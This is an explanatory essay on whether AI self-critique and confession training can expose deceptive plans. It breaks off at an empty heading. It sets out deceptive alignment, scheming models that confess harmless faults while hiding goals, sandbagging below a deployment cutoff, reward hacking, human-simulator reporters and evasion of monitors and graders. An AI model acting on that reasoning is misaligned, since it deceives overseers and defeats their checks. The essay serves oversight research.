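# Can an AI system's self-critique expose its own deceptive plans, and would it still do so beyond human intelligence?

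## What it means for a model to detect its own deception

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue whatever text it receives by training on a very large body of text. Further training turns it into an assistant, which answers questions, or an agent, which also takes actions such as writing and running code, sending email and operating other software. The same model can do a piece of work and then comment on it, and developers increasingly use models this way. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own changes to a program and assistants that judge whether their own proposed actions are safe. The verdict often determines whether the action goes ahead.

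Self-critique is a model's examination of its own plan, reasoning or action for faults. Most faults are unintentional, such as a bug or an overlooked instruction, and finding them takes skill. Someone may also ask the model whether it meant anything in the work to mislead. Its answer is a self-report, a statement by the model about its own behaviour or aims. Skill alone does not guarantee a true self-report, because a model that has misled one person may have the same reason to mislead the next person who asks.

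### When a model reviews its own work

A model can review its own plans before it acts. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes two models that learned to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Among other things, the rules required the models to share their intentions with people, and to refuse and raise the matter openly when they could not comply.

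A model can also do the work and judge it in a single reply, for instance by writing a code change and then scoring its correctness out of ten. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a tool named report_scheming() alongside each step that served a hidden task.

More often the question comes in a later turn, once the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the developer then instructs the model to write a report. In it, the model has to list every explicit and implicit instruction that its answer should have met, judge whether the answer met each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

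Finally, developers can give the transcript to a new copy of the model in a separate conversation, without saying who wrote it. The copy has the same learned abilities, but it sees only what the developers paste in, which may leave out the reasoning behind the action.

Tests of these arrangements also differ in where the reviewed material comes from. In an on-policy test, the model reviews text or actions it produced itself, while in an off-policy test, researchers give it material from elsewhere, such as a fixed set of examples. Deployed agents mostly review their own work, so a good result on fixed examples may not carry over to them.

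### Why overseers want models to criticise themselves

People have supervised language models mainly by reading and grading their outputs. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when people cannot do this reliably unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two standard definitions that stress different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define scalable oversight as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

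The quantity of AI output is already a problem. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. The other problem is longer-term. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) argues for training models to find faults in other models' output because models will keep improving while human intelligence will not.

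*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several proposed remedies: adversarial protocols (the best known is debate between AI systems), AI feedback that follows written principles, supervision of each step of a model's reasoning, and schemes that break a hard evaluation into pieces small enough for people to judge. Critique is also a remedy if, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) assumes, checking a critique is easier than checking the original work. For example, confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends this idea, suggesting that a person who cannot judge an output may still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

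Self-critique is attractive because the critic improves whenever the model does. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to answer and to criticise, and expected the critic to have any information about mistakes that the answerer had, although their measurements suggested that models leave some of it out of their critiques. Self-critique also avoids the expense of a separate monitor as capable as the agent it watches, which Lee and colleagues say developers seldom run for that reason. For now the case for self-critique rests on experiments, and Bodkin and colleagues find no documented example of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

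### Lies, deceptive plans and scheming

Philosophers don't fully agree on how to define a lie. On the traditional account in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement can still turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation invents a hiding place for his comrade, the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied even though what he said was true. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith does not lie, and neither does an actor speaking lines that the audience knows are fiction.

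Deception is broader than lying. The same entry describes Mary, who went out with her former boyfriend last night. When her present boyfriend asks if she has seen the man this week, she replies that he has been ill for a fortnight, which is true but implies that she hasn't. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts the ways a language model might mislead into fabrication, omission and what it calls pragmatic distortion, which covers Mary's answer. Pragmatic distortion also covers an agent that deletes the failing tests and then reports that every remaining test passes, which a check for false statements alone would miss.

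Self-critique should look for deceptive plans, which are courses of action that a model chooses partly because they will make someone believe something the model believes is false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by the same two parts, a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour. A model that invents a reference because it has misremembered has no such plan, even if the reference does a lot of damage.

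Scheming is narrower still. A model schemes when it pursues a hidden goal and deliberately conceals that goal from its overseers. OpenAI compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers the tracks. A trader who does this well looks law-abiding and successful to outsiders. Scheming involves deceptive plans, but a model can also plan to deceive without scheming. For example, it might falsely claim to have finished a task just to get a good mark, with no further purpose. Because a hidden goal is hard to observe, OpenAI and Apollo instead counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task.

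### Why behaviour rarely shows which of these occurred

These definitions all depend on what the model believed and intended, which is hard to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) approaches the problem through research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, however, acts on a view of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues reserve the term strategic deception for cases like the poker player's.

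One suggested test for the dog is to watch what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, the whining is probably a habit. The equivalent test for a language model is to change the prompt so that the supposed victim knows more or less than before, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has planned a deception or only learned a habit that has the same effect. In one case from Smith and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded a preference for certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned this concealment, or it may only have picked up a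 habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that telling the two apart would take further investigation.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. MASK, a test set that measures honesty under pressure, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, and it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, much as a novelist would. MASK would score the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the scene as real, partly because it very often named AI safety researchers when they asked it who would write such prompts.

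A prompt can even change what a model appears to believe. When the same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning, so firmly that they think the instruction changed its belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken, not lying.

Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. This requires no claim about inner experience. An observer who knows an animal's desires and sees its actions can work out its beliefs. But a language model's desires are also uncertain, and in plain conversation its only action is to produce more text. Smith and colleagues expect agents to reveal more about their beliefs, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

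Suppose a model misleads someone out of habit and, when asked, says it did so deliberately. A grader would probably count this confession as a successful self-critique, even though the model has given a false account of why it misled them.

Researchers try to get around the labelling problem with model organisms, models they deliberately train to have a known fault. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes one that works the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions and denies having any hidden goal unless the questioner supplies a password. Because the researchers planted the goal, they know the true answer. Smith and colleagues value such models but warn that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more reliably than what it believes. Models trained to lie often admit it as soon as they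 are asked, which makes them easy to catch and suggests that the lie involved little strategy.

### Three things that have to go right

Once a deceptive plan exists, self-critique exposes it only if three conditions hold:

P(exposed) = P(the model has access) × P(it is candid, given access) × P(the report is verified, given candour)

Access means the process writing the critique has the information that the plan was deceptive. A fresh copy of the model that reads an edited transcript may lack it. Candour means a model that has this information discloses it. Verification means the people or systems receiving the critique can tell whether it is true, which matters because models also make false confessions.

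The product follows from the rules of conditional probability, so the three factors need not be independent. If each factor is 0.9, self-critique exposes about 73% of deceptive plans, and if any factor is zero, it exposes none. Lee and colleagues score their agents with a product of the same form, multiplying the probability that an attack succeeds by the probability that a successful attack goes undetected.

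A clean self-critique proves little, because the model may have had no deception to report, may lack access to its own deception, or may be withholding what it knows. OpenAI attributes most failures of its confession method to genuine confusion, which would make them failures of access. But OpenAI has also warned that, after training against scheming, a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better.

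### What a good detection rate can hide

Any check can fail in two ways. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as flagging something safe and a missed detection as passing something unsafe. Researchers often combine both into one figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how common deception is.

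Suppose an agent carries out 1,000,000 tasks, and 100 of them involve deception. A self-check catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the tasks without deception.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alarms in this example are true, a problem that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls the base-rate trap. If π is the share of cases that are deceptive, s the share of deceptive cases that the check catches, and q the share of honest cases that it flags, then the share of alarms that are true is πs / (πs + (1 − π)q). For even half the alarms to be true with s unchanged, the check could flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 honest cases. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would usually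 miss more deceptive cases.

Misbehaviour as rare as in the example is plausible. In one study, OpenAI used about 100,000 conversations so that it could estimate rates of misbehaviour as low as 0.001%, a tenth of the rate assumed here.

Suppose the 10 missed cases are the only strategic ones, and the other 90 were careless claims to have finished a job. The check still catches 90% of deception, with an AUROC of about 0.95, but it catches no scheming. If access and verification were perfect throughout, average candour would be 0.9 while candour about scheming was zero, and an evaluator could not detect this gap without first knowing which 10 cases were strategic.

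## The view that a model knows what it did and can be trained to say so

The most hopeful view of self-critique is that a model which deceives someone usually has the information that it did so, and can be trained to report it. On this view, getting the model to be candid is harder than giving it access to the information. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) write in *Spilling the Beans* that the main weakness of questioning a model about its aims is "that models can lie". They train a model to admit simple factual errors in the hope that it will also admit hidden aims. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons that make altered models describe their own acquired habits, and concluded that the training draws out knowledge the models already had. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI defend the company's confession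 reports by arguing that "telling the truth is easier than making an elaborate lie".

### What the critic shares with the planner

Barak and colleagues point out that when a model writes a confession in the same conversation as its answer, the confession can draw on reasoning that the model never wrote down. The model uses the same weights for both, and these numbers, fixed by training, hold whatever it has learned, including its habits. Its attention mechanism, which lets each new word draw on earlier ones, can also read the activations behind the answer, which are temporary numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes a particular text.

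An outside monitor has only the text. A fresh copy of the model has the same weights but must recompute the activations from whatever transcript it receives. Barak and colleagues had not yet measured how much the shared activations help. They could do so by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis. It found that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than other models can, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were also a better guide to its behaviour than explanations from stronger models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a test in which models predicted sampling temperature, the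 setting that controls how random their output is, no better for themselves than for other models. Some apparent self-knowledge may just be general reasoning about how language models behave.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Split Personality Training*, using a replica of an Anthropic model organism. The replica, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, was trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for population figures after the names of countries, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of weights trained for honest review and switched them on only after the model had answered.

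| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altered model, no extra weights | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the same answers | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Altered model with extra weights | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The written reviews often named the exact bias that the model had exploited, which an outside reader could not have known. This is good evidence that the weights hold knowledge an honest critic can use, but weaker evidence that the critic remembers a particular plan. The altered model had learned about the invented biases in general, so it could have noticed a population figure in its answer and inferred the bias from that. In a variant that let the critic read the original activations unaltered, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%, although that variant also restricted what the extra weights could learn. The ordinary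 Llama also had no training in honest review, so some of the gap between it and the critic may come from that training rather than from the shared weights. Giving the ordinary Llama the same training would have made the comparison fairer.

### Why the critic might keep up

A separate monitor can fall behind the model it watches and miss plans it cannot understand, but a critic that shares the planner's weights should keep up because it improves along with the planner. Li and colleagues expect their method to become more useful as models get better at introspection, and Shenoy and colleagues found that their add-ons worked better in larger models.

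The critic's job is also often easier than the planner's. Checking that a letter's sentences alternate between exactly 12 and 18 words, for instance, is easier than writing such a letter. A deceptive plan should take even less work to uncover, since the model made it deliberately. Barak and colleagues argue that the more blatant and intentional the misconduct, the more easily the model should be able to produce convincing evidence of it. For example, a model that deleted failing tests can point to the deletion.

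However, a model that is better at finding its own deceptions may also be better at describing them as something else.

### Two ways to train candour

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of *Introspection Adapters*, distinguishes two ways in which training might make self-reports honest. In the first, developers find questions on which the model lies, train it to answer them truthfully, and hope that it becomes more honest elsewhere. This depends on the model lying in the training cases. Training it to say that elephants are larger than mice achieves nothing, because it would have said so anyway.

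The other is to create an honest-only channel, a marked part of the output in which the model never gains anything by deceiving. Marks compares it to the chain of thought, where models sometimes write "let's hack" before cheating on a task, apparently because hiding the cheating there has never raised their score. OpenAI's confessions are an attempt to build another such channel.

These mechanisms require opposite things from training. Correction depends on honesty spreading from the training questions to everything else, while an honest-only channel works only if it picks up the model's knowledge from its ordinary replies without its dishonesty. Marks thinks this should be possible, but in early attempts by Marks's group, the channel repeated the lies that the researchers had trained the model to tell in its ordinary replies.

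There is better evidence that training a model to be honest in some contexts makes it more honest in others. Most experiments use models trained to lie, and those lies may be unlike the ones that arise in commercial models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often made false claims about the censored subjects but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the knowledge. The researchers trained one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with censorship. Over ten answers to each question, the share of relevant facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples did not contain those facts, so the model must already have known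 them.

Honesty may not explain the whole rise. Training on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. The same study shows that a model can recognise its own false answers without reliably admitting to them. When the researchers presented a model's answers as another model's work, it identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

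Other attempts to make honesty training generalise have gone less well. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, models trained to say whether they had lied did poorly on new kinds of lie, barely beating models that had only been prompted. Dietz and colleagues built an honest reviewer that handled most kinds of misconduct missing from its training, but did very badly on fabricated statistics. They suspect that a model can make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, the model has no access to the information it would need to confess, and training it to be candid would not fix that.

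### The case for a separate reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. Suppose one score covers both the answer and what the model says about it. Training on that score teaches the model to hide cheating. If it cheats on a coding test, it might earn 1.0 by hiding this but 0.2 by admitting it, because the admission leads the grader to mark the answer down.

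OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately. The confession doesn't affect the answer's reward and is scored only for honesty. Barak and colleagues liken this to an anonymous tip line that pays offenders for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of their crimes. If an accurate report earns 0.5, the rewards change as follows (all figures are illustrative).

| | One combined score | Separate reward for the report |
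|---|---:|---:|
| Cheat and hide it | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.0 = 1.0 |
| Cheat and admit it | 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The model now earns more reward for admitting that it cheated than for hiding it, but cheating itself earns as much reward as before. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The table assumes a grader that always recognises an accurate report. Let h be the probability that the grader accepts an honest admission, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. The expected rewards are then

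admit: 1 + 0.5h

hide: 1 + 0.5d

and admitting pays better only if h is greater than d. If h is 0.9 and d is 0.5, admitting earns 1.45 and hiding earns 1.25. But if the truth is complicated and the denial is plausible, h might be 0.6 and d 0.8. Admitting then earns 1.30 and hiding earns 1.40, so the training would teach the model to lie in its confessions. A larger reward for the report would not help, because it would strengthen the incentive without changing its direction.

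Barak and colleagues allow that the confession grader can be fooled. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of passing a coding task's tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. The confession grader may be just as easy to trick, in which case lying to it would also work half the time. But a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and confessing earns more reward than lying as long as the confession grader confirms such a demonstration more than half the time.

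OpenAI tried this with the letters of 12-word and 18-word sentences, using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to put false labels such as "(12)" after its sentences, and the grader missed a growing share of the failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. The result fits the argument, but a wrong word count is easy to confirm once pointed out. A grader may have much more trouble confirming that an agent chose a research plan to mislead its supervisors, even if the agent admits it.

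The grader also works without a record of what the model did. Barak and colleagues count this as an advantage because developers can add confessions to all their ordinary training, not just to a few special safety exercises, and can expand them as training grows. Without such a record, however, only the grader's judgement keeps h above d.

### What the view predicts

If a critic benefits from sharing weights with the model it critiques, a model should report on its own conduct more accurately than a different model of equal ability and training that reads the same text. The advantage should be largest when the text contains the least evidence of that conduct. If the different model does just as well, developers could use a separate monitor with no loss of accuracy.

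If the view is right, deliberate deception should also be the easiest misconduct to get a model to confess, and most failures to confess should come from confusion. It would count against the view if a model planned to mislead in its chain of thought and then denied this in its confession.

Partial confessions are harder to score. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model could read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Full confessions on this test appeared to become less common after confession training. Barak and colleagues read the misses and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Such a confession describes the act accurately but omits the intention that makes a plan deceptive.

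If this view is right, training a model to admit one kind of dishonesty should make it admit other kinds more often, without a matching rise in false confessions. Tests need to count false confessions as well as admissions, because a model that has only learned to say yes more often would pass a test that counts admissions alone. A model could fit this view and still leave some faults unmentioned. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer honestly when asked about a fault but never mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

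As models improve, their confessions should stay at least as accurate, provided that graders can still check them. If accuracy falls first on the plans that graders find hardest to follow, then the graders' checks were keeping the model honest. In that case, having the same weights produce both the plan and the confession will not be enough to keep confessions accurate once models are more capable than their graders.

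Finally, the reward calculations cover only what the model receives in training. They leave out anything it might lose afterwards, for instance if developers respond to a confession by retraining it to remove a hidden goal. On this view, a model with such a goal will confess anyway, because its training has reinforced honest reports.

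## The view that a scheming model would also corrupt its critique

A model with a hidden goal has a reason not to confess it, because developers might retrain the model. On the second view of self-critique, the check therefore fails in the cases where developers need it most. One argument for this view is based on the model's motives. Another is based on what training can teach, and it applies even to a model with no wish to deceive anyone.

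### Why a hidden goal would affect the critique

Suppose a model plants a security flaw in its developer's software, intending to use the flaw later. If the developers ask whether anything in the work was meant to mislead them, a truthful answer would end the plan, so the model has the same reason to give a false reassurance as it had to plant the flaw. Asking for a longer critique may not help, since the model can fill it with real but harmless faults.

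*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out the theory of deceptive alignment, which underlies this argument. Training adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well, but different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a model might end up with a goal other than the one its training rewards. If it also understands that training will change it when it scores badly, it has a reason to score well for the time being.

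Their example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Only the first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training replaces that goal with reaching A.

| Strategy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
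| Pretend until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

If the model is run m times after training, it can visit B m times by pretending during training, but only once by going to B immediately. The longer it expects to be in use, the more it gains by waiting.

Confession training rewards honest reports, so a scheming model would report honestly wherever that was safe. It could admit that it had deleted tests or missed instructions, which would do it no harm, and lie only about its hidden goal. Developers would find its confessions accurate whenever they could check them.

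The theory has three conditions. The model's goal must extend beyond the next training update, or it has nothing to protect. The model must know roughly what objective training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative".

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares schemers with models that aim only for a high score on the current task. Those models will deceive people when deception raises their score, but developers can get the truth from them by rewarding it more. Carlsmith calls this an honest test, in which developers arrange the model's real options so that revealing its aims is its best choice. OpenAI's reward for accurate confessions works in much the same way. But developers don't know a schemer's goals, so they don't know what to offer it. Even an attractive offer may be worth less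 to the schemer than the power it might gain later by keeping quiet.

Carlsmith's gut estimate was a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would scheme, if it pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation and was trained with the standard methods of 2023. The estimate rests largely on a counting argument. Few goals lead to high scores in their own right, but almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could motivate a model to score well as a means to that goal. However, training does not pick goals at random. In Carlsmith's analogy, a district may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a diner who prefers Mexican food will still eat at a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith therefore relies on a looser version of the argument, that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight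 unless something in training works against it.

If the motive argument is right, a clean critique is almost no evidence about whether a model is scheming. Suppose the probability of scheming is 25% before the critique, and honest models always write clean critiques. A clean critique would lower that probability to about 14% if schemers confessed half the time, but would leave it at 25% if they never confessed.

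The argument also depends on the goal behind the plan controlling the critique. People who favour an honest-only channel dispute this, and the reviewer that Dietz and colleagues built exposed a model trained to deny its conduct. But that model's denial was a trained habit, and a model that had worked out for itself why it should stay silent might be harder to expose.

### The diamond in the vault

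*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a failure that requires no hidden goal. The general problem is how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot see it for themselves.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake.

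To predict the footage in the second case, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

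Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* expresses the predictor's inferences in human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

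| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the footage | The diamond | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* likewise compare two worlds with identical footage. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, whatever happened to the diamond.

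For any case x, let k(x) be the answer that follows from what the model knows, and h(x) the answer that a person would reach from the evidence they can see. The translator outputs k(x) and the simulator outputs h(x). Let C be the set of training cases. People label all of these correctly and the model also knows the truth about them, so the label y(x) equals both h(x) and k(x). For any way ℓ of scoring errors, the total losses over C are

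L(translator) = Σ ℓ(k(x), y(x))

L(simulator) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y(x))

and these are equal, because k(x) = h(x) throughout C. The reporters give different answers only where k(x) ≠ h(x), and C contains no such case. Ten times as many labels of the same kind would leave the losses equal. Which reporter the developers get then depends on something other than the labels, such as which one the training method finds more easily.

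### A missing guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They call an answer honest if the agent itself considers it the most probable. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. They prove that a training method with no preference among the agents that earn the most reward may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label simple programs as working or broken. A model trained on those labels could learn to recognise broken code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Nobody would see the difference until the model was given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

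Because the theorem uses the word "may", it rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not prove that dishonesty will follow or establish how probable it is. It covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it does not apply to methods that reward a model for what researchers find inside it.

Christiano and colleagues are similarly strict, and reject a training method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They want methods that still work however capable models become. The Alignment Research Center wrote in its announcement of a prize for solutions that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". A developer who trains a model on confessions that can be checked therefore has no proof either way about whether it will be honest in those that can't.

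### From diamonds to intentions

Christiano and colleagues chose a question about a diamond partly because it has a plain factual answer. They avoided asking what the AI was trying to do or whether it was lying, which are the questions a self-critique has to answer. People can sometimes check where a diamond is by opening the vault, but they have no equally direct way to tell whether a plan is deceptive. A grader has to judge from the available evidence, so a critic trained on the grader's verdicts may learn to report only the faults that the grader would find.

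Having the critic share weights with the planner may make this worse, despite its advantages. A planner that predicts the world well also needs a good model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that a reporter trained together with the predictor would reuse that model. The critic would then have what it needs to be either a direct translator or a human simulator.

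A schemer would lie where lying serves its goal, whereas a human simulator would be wrong wherever people would be wrong, even when the error makes the model look worse. For example, if a harmless plan looks suspicious to a reviewer, a simulator will confess to a deception that never took place. Researchers could look for the simulator's errors by asking questions in which the model has no stake, choosing ones they can answer correctly but the original graders would have got wrong.

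### Why biased labels are worse than noisy ones

So far the training labels have been perfect. Now suppose people label a million cases and press the wrong button in a random 5% of them. These errors follow no pattern, so neither reporter can predict them, and each gets about 50,000 answers marked wrong.

Suppose also that in 1,000 of the million cases the evidence misleads everyone who looks at it. The simulator predicts the mistaken belief and usually matches the label. The translator gives the true answer and usually gets it marked wrong. If r is the rate of random errors and b is the share of cases in which people are misled, the expected error rates are

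simulator: r

translator: r + b(1 − 2r)

With r = 0.05 and b = 0.001, the simulator gets about 50,000 answers marked wrong and the translator about 50,900. The random errors affect both equally and average out with more labels. The misleading cases always count against the translator, so its disadvantage grows in proportion to the number of labels.

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for this situation. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it earns the most reward possible under any change in its circumstances, and they show that every such agent simulates the evaluator if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern. No real model meets that standard, and a weak one might never learn a bias that affects one label in a thousand, but a more capable model is more likely to learn it.

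Christiano and colleagues think developers could probably control the damage. Developers could mark an answer wrong only when people are confident it is wrong, train AI critics to point out reasons for doubt, and recheck the few examples that push training hardest towards the simulator. If the training method already tended to produce the translator, a small bias would not outweigh that tendency. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard the method's own tendency as the more basic problem.

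### Could honesty be easier to learn?

One reason to expect training to favour the translator is that the predictor has already computed the diamond's location. The translator only has to retrieve it, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Developers could strengthen this tendency by penalising complicated reporters.

Christiano and colleagues accept this for small predictors. But the simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while translation can keep getting harder. A predictor that represents the vault as atoms or physical fields may need a long chain of definitions to get from those to "diamond". Beyond some size, simulating a person is the simpler solution. The reply is therefore less convincing the further a model's concepts are from human ones.

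Penalising slow reporters looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason through each case again from the footage. This helps only if the training cases are hard enough to make that reasoning slow. Christiano and colleagues could neither show that such a set of cases exists nor rule it out.

Developers could also compare answers across similar cases. If tampering is obvious in one case and hidden in another that is nearly identical, a simulator will report only the obvious one. But a simulator could learn to predict what would satisfy people who make such comparisons. Using better-informed labellers has the same weakness. Someone who planned the tampering can label it correctly even if it would fool an onlooker, but the reporter can learn to simulate a more thorough human investigator. It would still miss tricks that no person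 could understand. Christiano and colleagues argue that using debate between AI systems to inform the labellers does not remove this problem in the worst case.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different method, which trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and makes its answers depend on the evaluator's quality. Developers then ask the model for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. The model might extend the pattern from weak to strong evaluators to the truth, or only to a somewhat more careful person, and labels from fallible evaluators cannot fully settle which it has learned.

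Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. In the meantime, the three suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This needs only one honest reporter in each case, as long as developers never reward reporters simply for raising alarms.

### Could honesty come before any hidden goal?

A model might become honest before it can scheme. Until it understands that it is in training, it has no reason to pretend. Carlsmith points out that during this period training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward on the current task. Developers could strengthen the pressure against such goals by creating situations that tempt the model to give up reward for them. If the model already valued honesty by the time it understood training, it would have no hidden goal to protect.

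A model could also learn to scheme before it learns to be honest. Language models learn about AI training from their initial training text, before developers teach them to behave as honest assistants. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may learn what training rewards faster than training can change the model's goals. It would then behave well for strategic reasons, and training would do little more to change those goals.

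Pretending might not protect the model's goal, though. Carlsmith imagines a person who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts their brain to make them better at stacking. By the end, they might be obsessed with bricks, or at least prefer different charities. Training might likewise wear away a hidden goal even while the model performs perfectly. This possibility weakens the case for scheming as a strategy, but it would deter only a model that expected to lose its goal this way.

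Early honesty training would not prevent a human simulator. If developers taught the model honesty using questions that people could check, it may have learned from the start to say what people would believe.

### Do current models have goals stable enough to hide?

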